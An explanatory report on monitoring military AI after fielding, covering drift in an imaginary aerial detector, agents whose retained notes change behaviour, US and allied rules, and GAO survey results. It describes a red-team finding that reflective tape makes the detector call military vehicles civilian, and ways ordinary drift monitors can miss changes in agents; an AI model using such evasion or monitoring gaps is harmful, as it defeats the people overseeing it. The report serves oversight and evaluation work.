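# Monitoring military AI systems after they are fielded

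## What can change after a military AI system is fielded

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in aerial photographs, steer drones, rank targets and draft plans. Before such a system enters service, testers measure how well it works on images, documents and exercises they choose. The system is fielded, or deployed, when it enters real military use, even in part. After that, the weather, the enemy, the sensors, the software and the users' habits can all change, so the test results may no longer hold. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a fielded system, its users or its effects to detect changes and act on them.

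The way a fielded system is used can change within months. Palantir's Maven Smart System fuses intelligence feeds for US commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the conflict with Iran, or about 340 a day. He added that operational units rebuild the process they receive. So even if the code had not changed, a test from January would reflect a smaller user base, a slower tempo and perhaps a different procedure.

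### Four kinds of system

An aerial object detector draws boxes around the kinds of objects it was trained to find in photographs or video taken from above. Each box has a label, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* gives a headline figure of 2.2 seconds for Ukrainian software to find Russian equipment. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, and the figure does not measure accuracy. A detector is relatively easy to check because an analyst can look at the boxes afterwards and consult other sources.

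Target recognition on a drone uses the same sort of model, shrunk to fit a small computer in the aircraft, and its output feeds into the steering. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") describes software at the Ukrainian front that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it, and guides the drone towards it. There may be no second check of the target. If the drone carries explosives, the blast can destroy the camera's recording.

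A decision-support system ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who keeps the formal decision. Many now run on language models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, drew over 1.6 million users in its first six months, and they deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026). The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced a tool that lets all three million staff build their own assistants without coding, for example to write after-action reports, and share them immediately. These assistants mostly do office work rather than targeting. But an assistant shared so soon after it is built is unlikely to have a test record to compare its later behaviour against. Its underlying model, the documents it draws on and the questions users ask can all change.

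An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often keeping a memory. Several agents can work as a team. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* presents as a way to turn intelligence into options for commanders faster. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), the Pentagon says they do not autonomously select or strike targets.

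*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team of AI agents that plans military campaigns. A controlling agent receives a campaign objective and divides the work among three subagents. One models supplies, another strike options, and the third what intelligence to collect. The controlling agent merges their answers into plans and keeps its planning history from one session to the next. Each step feeds the next, so small variations add up, and two staffs who give the system identical inputs can get different plans even if neither made a mistake.

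An agent that keeps notes, unlike a detector with fixed software, can change without anyone declaring a change. This matters because established testing treats evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system, as Richard and colleagues infer from 240 documented test practices. In another of their scenarios, a system that maintains the picture of ships at sea passes its own earlier inferences to the next watch, mixed in with real sightings. Its version number stays the same, so no rule calls for a new test. Ordinary drift monitoring can miss this because it mostly tracks inputs and confidence scores, while the change is in what the agent retains, which tools it picks and how it interprets its goal. The argument is based on the known properties of agents and test methods, without experiments on fielded systems, so it identifies what to monitor but not how often problems occur.

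### A year in the life of an aerial detector

An imaginary detector enters service in September. Its testers scored it on several thousand images for which they had the ground truth, meaning the confirmed right answers. It found 90 of every 100 military vehicles, and 95 of every 100 boxes it labelled "military" were right. Those figures are part of its baseline, the recorded performance or behaviour with which people compare later measurements. Its approved operating conditions are temperate farmland without snow, one type of camera, and an opponent who drives military vehicles.

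When it snows in December, the images fill with white roofs, churned tracks and long shadows, and the detector begins to miss vehicles. In February the squadron fits a new camera with finer resolution and different colour processing, and the number of misses jumps again. Both are cases of drift, a change over time that makes earlier test results a poor guide to present performance. Specifically, they are data drift, because the inputs the system receives have changed but what counts as a vehicle has not.

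*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sudden drift from gradual drift and notes that some drift recurs, so practitioners can use their knowledge of the environment to prepare for it. A squadron can plan for winter, for example, without waiting for an alarm. A new camera is even easier to account for, because the squadron knows the date it was fitted.

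In April, the opponent has lost many of its military trucks and starts using civilian ones. Before, 98 of every 100 trucks of a common farm model were civilian, and the detector labelled them all "civilian". Now 30 of every 100 carry ammunition, so the label is right only 70 times in 100. This drop in accuracy is harder to notice because the pictures look the same and the confidence scores have not changed. It is an example of concept drift, a change in what the right answer is for a given input. If *x* is the image and *y* is the right answer, data drift is a change in p(*x*), how often each sort of image turns up, while concept drift is a change in p(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the image. The two can happen together.

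Retraining on more pictures does not help here, as long as a truck full of flour and a truck full of shells look the same in the pictures. It could even do harm, because if the developers teach the detector to label that model of truck "military", 70 of every 100 trucks it flags will be civilian. The analysts need other information, such as where the truck was loaded and which vehicles it travels with, or an instruction to stop relying on that label.

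In June a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, discovers that a few strips of reflective tape on a vehicle's bonnet change the system's classification from "military" to "civilian". This is a vulnerability, a weakness that an opponent can use to make a system fail, mislead its users or reveal data. It is not drift, because the weakness already existed in September and the system is still as accurate on ordinary images. The army has only now learned of it, but the opponent may have known for months. A conventional security test could easily have missed it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that penetration testers may stick to familiar software flaws and never examine how a slightly altered input causes a wrong classification.

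By August the developers have dealt with the snow, the camera and the tape, and the analysts no longer rely on the truck label. Once again 95 of every 100 "military" boxes are right. But the command likes the detector and now uses it over five times as much ground. In September the analysts received 200 boxes a week, of which 10 were wrong, and had half an hour to check each one. Now the same analysts receive 1,000, of which 50 are wrong, and have six minutes for each. More mistakes reach the people who order strikes, and civilians suffer the consequences. This is an ethical effect, meaning an effect on civilians, operators, rights or accountability that can arise whether or not a system performs to specification. The accuracy figure is 95 per cent on both dates, so outcomes need to be measured separately. In one early case, the US use of targeting AI in Somalia, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi,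 2026) found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm.

### The monitoring cycle

Finding such changes and acting on them is a cycle that starts with recording. The records a fielded system sends back are called telemetry. For the detector, these are a sample of images, the boxes and confidence scores, the software and camera versions, and whether the analyst accepted or rejected each box. The unit that uses the system has to do the recording, or at least leave the recorder on, because nobody else is there.

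The programme office, which buys and maintains the system, or the supplier could then compare the records with the baseline. The comparison is only as good as the baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that test data become outdated and need regular updating. If the baseline contained only summer images, every snowfall would look like a serious problem.

The monitor raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a preset limit. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, methods built for quick detection tend to produce more false alarms, and a unit that has responded to several false alarms may ignore the next one. Whoever sets the limit decides how much failure can occur without an alarm, which is a reason to give an independent body, such as a test organisation outside the programme, a say in it.

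Once a change is detected, finding its cause usually takes several parties. Kapusta and colleagues list changed input data, worn sensors, failing actuators, material fatigue and continued learning in service among the causes of drift. A fall in detections could result from snow, a dirty lens, a faulty update, enemy deception or an empty road. The unit using the system knows about the lens and the road, the supplier knows about the update, and intelligence staff may know about the deception.

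Four responses are then open:

- Restrict the system, for instance by forbidding its use over snow or demanding a second source for every truck. A commander can do this within the hour.
- Repair it, by fixing software or replacing a part. This normally falls to the supplier.
- Retrain it on new data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, describes a plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. Such footage ages too, as tactics and equipment move on.
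- Withdraw it. Among the questions in CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a self-assessment guide for Pentagon offices, is whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a capability. It is much easier to agree on those before a unit has come to depend on the tool.

A repaired or retrained system is partly new, so it needs to be approved again and given a new baseline. Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise checking that the fix has not broken something that used to work. When several models pass outputs to one another, that means testing the changed model alone and then the whole system.

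In practice, monitoring does not always follow a neat cycle. Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, include nearly all these activities under "maintaining assurance" but do not put them in a fixed order. Some run continuously, others periodically, and others only after an event. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unanticipated risk may have appeared. They do not assign roles, and the division of labour above is only one plausible arrangement. Contracts can disrupt it, because a programme office without rights to the data may have to rely on the supplier to tell it whether the product still works. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists monitoring performance and obtaining data rights among the long-standing difficulties of federal AI purchases.

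### Six categories of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-4. It offers a general scheme that sorts monitoring into six categories, drawn from workshops and a literature review. It presents the categories as largely separate, with some overlap. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scheme to the imaginary detector.

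| Category | NIST's question | For the aerial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of military vehicles found, by season and camera |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delays, outages, lost video links |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Minutes per check, share of boxes that analysts reject |
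| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Tape on bonnets, tampering with training data |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Use outside the approved operating conditions |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Civilian deaths and damage where units rely on it |

Drift belongs mainly under functionality, and vulnerabilities belong under security. Ethical effects fall under several categories. The analyst's limit of six minutes per box belongs under human factors, and a breach of the rules on targeting belongs under compliance. Harm to civilians comes closest to large-scale impacts, though "human flourishing" is a poor measure for a targeting tool. Rao and colleagues limit their scope to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out wider social indicators. Counting the dead in a village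 weeks after a strike is at the edge of that scope or beyond it, so an army could run a check in every row of the table and still not make that count.

### Why war is harder than a hospital or a bank

An opponent in war has every reason to change its behavior to defeat a military AI system. It can hide from a detector, and it can also corrupt what the detector learns. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that an attacker may introduce concept drift on purpose. An army does this when it moves its ammunition into farm trucks because it has noticed which vehicles get hit. Hospitals also monitor their models for drift, but their patients rarely try to defeat the software. Banks do face similar pressure from fraudsters, though the people who collect their data seldom come under fire, as they may in war.

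Ground truth is also scarce. After a strike there may be nobody on the ground to establish what the vehicle was, whereas a biopsy can settle what a scan showed and a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Misses are even harder to check, because a tank that the detector doesn't mark leaves no record unless it turns up later, for example by opening fire. (Banks have a mild form of this problem, as they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.) Rao and colleagues cite research that describes confirmed answers as often late, costly or unavailable in civilian settings too, so the difference is one of degree. An army can partly remedy this by placing its own vehicles where its drones can see them and checking what the detector reports. This works very well for testing the effects of snow and new cameras, but it covers only the enemy tricks that the army can imagine.

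Broken communications reduce the records available for monitoring. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and a constant link") describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming, though it cannot yet fully replace the operator. If a drone fails while it has no link, its telemetry may never arrive. The flights that do send records back will tend to be those that met the least jamming, so their average is likely to overstate the system's performance.

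Secrecy separates people who would need to work together. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Retraining therefore competes for scarce secure computers, and a supplier's engineers may not be allowed to see the images on which their product failed. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor anything in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks. Outside researchers see even less. Richard and colleagues concede that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps they describe, and that people who rely on public documents would be unable to tell.

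## What official rules require after fielding

Monitoring costs money and staff time, so it is most likely to happen when somebody has a duty to do it. A few official documents on military AI assign a named official duties to carry out after a system enters service. Many more recommend practices, state principles or call for further documents. In the United States, the clearest duties are in a testing manual, but it doesn't cover some of the systems now spreading fastest.

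### The Pentagon's testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, requires operational and live-fire testing to continue after fielding. In operational testing, military test organisations try out a system under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing assesses how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The table lists the duties most relevant to monitoring and applies them to the imaginary aerial detector, which encountered snow, a new camera and armed farm trucks in its first year.

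| Who has the duty | Requirement | For the aerial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Set criteria that trigger new tests and performance reports after fielding | Retest before the first winter |
| Programme manager | Give testers the developer's datasets, trained models and data rights | Testers can score the model themselves |
| Authors of the test strategy | List measures that need fresh evaluation as sensors, data and threats change | The new camera, the farm trucks |
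| Authors of the test strategy | Plan how to spot changes in design or environment that may call for more tests | Snow, the date of the camera change |
| Test organisations | Support alerts, automatic shut-off and a return to an earlier version | Go back to the old software after a faulty update |
| Test organisations | Enable timely detection of data drift | Snow and camera, but not the trucks |

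These obligations fall on identifiable people. A programme manager who fields a detector without criteria for retesting it has broken department policy, unless someone approved an exception. Test organisations must also keep a set of test data hidden from the developers, which makes later comparisons more trustworthy.

The duty on drift requires less than it seems to. It is six words long in the original and sets no method, threshold or time limit. "Enable" is also a weak verb, since a test organisation could arguably comply by making sure that the detector records the information needed to find drift, even if nobody looks for it. The duty also covers only data drift. The farm trucks are a case of concept drift, so they fall only under the more general duty to re-evaluate a system as threats change.

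The squadron that flies the detector has no specific duty. The manual assigns duties to acquisition executives, programme managers and test organisations, although the squadron has the images and knows the local conditions, such as whether it snowed.

A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It is written mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the detector did. The Department of Defense promised to extend the manual when test procedures for the excluded techniques mature. Until then, the Pentagon's most explicit rules on monitoring do not cover the language models on GenAI.mil or agents built on such models.

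Managers also have plenty of advice to use with the manual, including two guidebooks that the Pentagon's developmental testing office published in February 2025. One covers AI-enabled systems and the other covers autonomous systems. Both help engineers plan developmental testing, which they do while still building a system. Managers are not required to follow the guidebooks.

The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's AI office released in 2023, deals with monitoring more directly. The last of its six activities is to detect problems through continuous monitoring. The toolkit is voluntary, but the manual requires operational testing to fit into the toolkit's life cycle. Some of the toolkit's advice may therefore have become compulsory for the systems the manual covers, though nobody has specified which steps.

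### The June 2026 memorandum and the documents it ordered

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It replaced a memorandum of President Biden's and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, with no exception for generative AI. These bodies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

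The word "outcomes" could matter a good deal because it can be read to include what happened to the people in the truck, as well as whether the label was right. But the definition describes an ability, so an agency could buy a detector with excellent logs, never open them, and still argue that the system is controllable.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to mean in practice that a system is tested before deployment and "monitored while it runs". That is a sensible reading of the policy's purpose, but it goes further than the policy's wording. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He doubts whether people will trust this White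 House to carry out the accountability provisions.

Two other details weaken the memorandum as a source of duties. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and repairing degraded performance, but none of its public orders uses the term. It also gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. However, one clause would stop suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would at least make some changes visible to the government.

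Much therefore depends on three documents that Trump ordered.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, was first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The 2023 version requires further testing when a system is changed after initial operational testing, to check that its safety features still work. A revised version was due on 3 September 2026, but no report of one had appeared by early December 2026.

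The governance policy for AI in national security systems was due the same day, with requirements for implementation and reporting. It is to follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. Those rules require agencies to monitor high-impact AI continuously, so the policy could require monitoring itself rather than only the ability to monitor.

The standard testing methods were due for White House review by 3 October. They are to cover the sustainment of high-security AI systems (keeping them working after fielding). The methods will be published only "where appropriate", and parts may be classified.

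The status of the governance policy and the testing methods is less certain than that of the directive. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish either, so the lack of public information about them is only weak evidence that they are late.

The memorandum calls for the directive to be reviewed every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. That could help, because a rule written for one generation of models would not have to wait a decade to be updated. Senator Ruben Gallego worried about revising the policy too quickly. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he pressed the Pentagon on what it was doing to prevent a 90-day rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

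Another question is which systems the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS would go further and treat a software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The definition matters for monitoring because the retesting rule was written for weapons, yet a programme that ranks targets and leaves the strike to a person can influence who dies as much as the guidance software in a drone. A broader definition would bring more decision-support systems under the rule.

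Even for a covered weapon, the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the directive's special senior-level review in cases of urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

### What a programme office would find

A duty is of little use if programme planners do not come across it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested whether planners would come across such duties when using the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. Their test was a paper exercise with two invented programmes. One is a targeting system that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and runs on computers near the front with poor connections. The other is a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes. The flight planner served as a control, because if the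 guidance was vague for both programmes, the fault would not be specific to AI.

They took both programmes through the planning phase and, for each of five concerns, asked whether the official documents gave a programme office something it could act on, such as a named role, required content or a decision point. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it did, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing meaningful.

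| Concern | Rating for the targeting system |
|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit |
| Data governance and data rights | Partial |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial |
| Lifecycle management | Partial |
| Human oversight | Partial |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, the problem under lifecycle management was that drift detection is not a standard technical control. Programme offices have instructions to monitor, but no baseline for identifying a shift in the data and no threshold for retraining. Lugo and Davis therefore expect some offices to treat a materially changed model as an ordinary software update. An office can write its own metrics and triggers, but if it does not know it needs them, the contractor will probably choose them.

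The traceability rating also matters for monitoring. No document clearly requires a programme to record which data, training settings, model weights and software went into each release. When the detector's misses jump after an update, a team without those records may be unable to tell whether the cause is a bug, poisoned training data or a bad component from another supplier. It may also be unable to go back to a version it knows to be good.

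One analyst assigned all the ratings, because only one of the study's two authors had experience of defence acquisition, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would agree. The study covers only the planning phase and does not look at any real programme. Its list of documents, compiled in November 2025, leaves out DoD Manual 5000.101, which requires triggers for retesting and mentions data drift. The study's claim that such triggers are missing therefore needs softening. Its finding that nothing sets a drift threshold still holds, because the manual does not set one either.

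The study also contains an error in the other direction. Some of its strongest support for monitoring comes from a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI, which covers contract terms for testing after purchase, independent evaluation and rollback. That memorandum exempts national security systems, and a targeting system is one. So the rating for lifecycle management may be too harsh about the manual's subject and too generous about contracts.

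### The dispute over speed

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that is in tension with much of this. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which might mean how well a model's behaviour matches what its users intend, or just agreement among offices.

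The strategy has two main instruments, a 30-day rule and a monthly Barrier Removal Board. Under the rule, the Pentagon's AI office must arrange with suppliers that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and this will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The board can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers".

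Whether the board can waive a rule depends on whether the rule comes from Congress or from the department. Congress requires operational testing of major weapons before full production, and the board cannot waive that. The post-fielding duties in the testing manual look like department policy, so the board probably can waive those. Congress could prevent this by writing the duties into law. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Many aim to speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks. One creates a steering committee of senior officials whose tasks include writing policy on evaluation.

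The strategy makes a better case than its language about blockers suggests. Hegseth wants to judge success by "continuous field experimentation", which means giving operators the tool, gathering feedback "within days not years", and updating it faster than the enemy can adapt. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had put it more simply a month earlier in Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025), promising to give people the capability, with training and support, so that they could start learning by using it.

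Analysts' feedback is a form of monitoring, at least if somebody records it and compares it over time. The analysts would notice on the first snowy morning that the detector was performing badly, while a formal retest on a test range might take until spring. Rapid updates also shorten the period in which an opponent can exploit a trick such as putting tape on a bonnet. A slow approval process can cause harm if it leaves soldiers with an older, worse model.

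But users can report only the problems they notice. They will complain about a slow screen or an absurd summary, but not about a tank that nobody spotted or a civilian truck that everyone still believes was carrying shells. The measures that the Department of War ordered are deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and "mission impact". Only the last could capture such errors, and the strategy does not define it. High usage can even be a sign of trouble, as it was when the detector's popularity overloaded its analysts. Yet future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission impact.

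Frequent replacement also limits how much anyone can learn about a given model. Suppose a model that summarises intelligence reports makes a serious error in 5 of every 100 summaries, and staff check 100 summaries a month against the originals. A new version makes serious errors in 8 of every 100. In its first month, there is an 18 per cent chance that the checkers find five or fewer, which would make it look no worse than the old model. If they raise the alarm at eight or more errors, the old model would have triggered it in 13 per cent of months even though its error rate had not changed. By the time they have enough evidence, the next model may have arrived. More checks would help, as would running both versions on the same reports, but these take planning and money.

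Not all critics of the strategy want to return to the old system. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of barriers necessary and long overdue, but they object that the capacity to evaluate models has not kept up. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators who do not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

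Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. The benchmark they cite, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, dates from 2025, and those models are no longer the frontier. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of seven priority projects and has made no statement about their status. Two of the seven, GenAI.mil and Agent Network, had launched by then, so the criticism is best read as being about the lack of evidence of results. They say that the June memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month, but its public text reads "without delay", and the 30 days come from the January strategy. Their point about capacity does not depend on any of this, because it rests on the memorandum making assurance one of its four pillars without naming a responsible office or directing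 any money to it.

*Governance as a "Blocker"* makes a more basic objection to the January strategy, arguing that oversight stops being a baseline and becomes a negotiable exception once a board can waive it. The article also objects to the strategy's requirement that contracts make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. This shifts risk management from the supplier to the government, which makes the government's own monitoring more important just as the rules for it become easier to waive.

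The Pentagon has partly addressed what is required after fielding. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as operational risks, which is at least a reminder that delay can cost lives. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Assigning responsibility does not inform the operator when a model's error rate rises.

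The June memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance, and Nguyen argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for paying only lip service to civil liberties.

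Both sides can find support in the texts, because the memorandum did not withdraw the January strategy. Hegseth told the AI office to align all existing AI guidance with his strategy, and five months later Trump told the Pentagon to align its policies with the memorandum. An official who has 30 days to field a model and a duty to test it rigorously will have to decide which order takes priority. The missing governance policy is the obvious place to settle this.

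### Allies and international commitments

Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive, so it binds the ministry's people, though it is not a statute. It provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers in defence organisations and treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life. Naming a senior officer helps with monitoring because someone must have the authority to act on an alarm. JSP 936 leaves the choice of measurements and limits largely to individual teams, much as the American manual does.

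NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. Under the principle of reliability, testing and assurance should cover a system's entire life cycle. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles are political commitments that each country has to turn into orders for its own forces. The 2024 revision also aims for shared testing arrangements across the alliance, which could eventually let members learn from one another's failures.

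The European Union has gone furthest in writing monitoring duties into law, but those duties don't cover military use. Article 2(3) of its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. If a police force later adopted the aerial detector, the Act would apply to that use and could require the police to monitor it, even though the military's use of the same software would remain exempt.

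The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States initiated and more than fifty states have endorsed, addresses systems that keep learning. Under the declaration, states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in "self-learning or continuously updating" capabilities. This comes closer than most of the American rules to addressing an agent that changes through its own notes. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and the clause is about safety features, so it would not cover an agent whose off switch still worked but whose plans got steadily worse.

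The oldest of these obligations, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is binding but does not mention AI. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, while the United States is not but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

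Whether Article 36 requires repeated review depends on when a changed weapon counts as new. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross includes weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. That would cover a drone whose developers retrained its target recognition so that it now selects different vehicles. It is harder to apply to small monthly updates, none of which seems important enough for legal review, or to a system whose behavior changes while its software stays the same. Reviewers also need facts about how the weapon behaves, so a state that does not monitor may not know that its last review is out of date. It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, because lawyers disagree on whether such software is a means or method of warfare.

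Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision does not yet require anyone to monitor anything, but states that want a monitoring requirement can ask for one during the talks.

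## What audits and surveys found about actual practice

Few people outside the armed forces have been able to check whether programmes follow these rules. The closest look so far is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one of its uses of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI.

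### Ten answers about monitoring

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four respondents told GAO that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets. The tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 memo, encourage real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, so a project that departs from it has not necessarily broken a rule.

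At least part of the explanation for the three "don't know" answers is fairly innocent. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, and someone building a prototype may not know who will run the finished system. But monitoring is easiest to arrange at that stage. If nobody plans for a drone to record its sensor data before impact, the programme may have to redesign the hardware later to get that information.

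The seven favourable answers are promises, and "continuously monitor" can mean very different things. If the programme office for the imaginary aerial detector had logged every confidence score and checked the average once a week, it could truthfully have answered yes. It might have noticed the snow but would have missed the farm trucks, which left the confidence scores unchanged. GAO did not inspect monitoring data, so its survey is not evidence of whether any of the seven projects collects ground truth, has set an alarm threshold, or would restrict a system after an alarm.

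GAO did not pick the ten cases at random, and it warned that the results do not generalise to the department. Ten cases are also too few to estimate how common monitoring is. Even if they had been a random sample from a long list, seven yes answers would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 per cent for the true share.

A small, hand-picked sample can establish that a problem exists. At least three projects had a respondent who could not say whether monitoring would happen, four years after the Pentagon adopted tenets that encourage it. The unfavourable answers are more believable than the favourable ones, since an official answering an auditor has little reason to invent a gap. The four offices that had identified no operational risks are harder to interpret, because their systems may be harmless office tools or nobody may have looked for any risks.

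Some of the written comments are more informative than the counts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO closely, describes a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force response complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Both are obstacles to monitoring. A unit on a classified network cannot use a monitoring checklist that exists only on an unclassified one, and a team that doesn't know what data a model was trained on will struggle to tell whether today's images differ from it.

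Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had started to, while seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Organisations often find it easier to create a board than to give it regular work, and this small difference fits that pattern.

### Staff, tasks and a council that stopped meeting

An organisation that wants to monitor its AI first needs to know what AI it has. Officials at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes, they thought the real number was probably higher and were seeking more information. The 378 also can't include, as separate uses, each of the hundreds of thousands of agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil.

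CDAO writes guidance and oversees policy for these uses, while the services and agencies carry it out and find their own staff. Within CDAO, the Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the division, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the division had filled only three. CDAO officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation that began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief. Until then, CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence.

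The division's seven empty posts matter more for shared work than for monitoring the aerial detector. With three people at the centre, each service is more likely to have to invent its own measures and learn about the same failure separately. The vacancies do not prove that nobody monitors the detector, because that was never the division's job.

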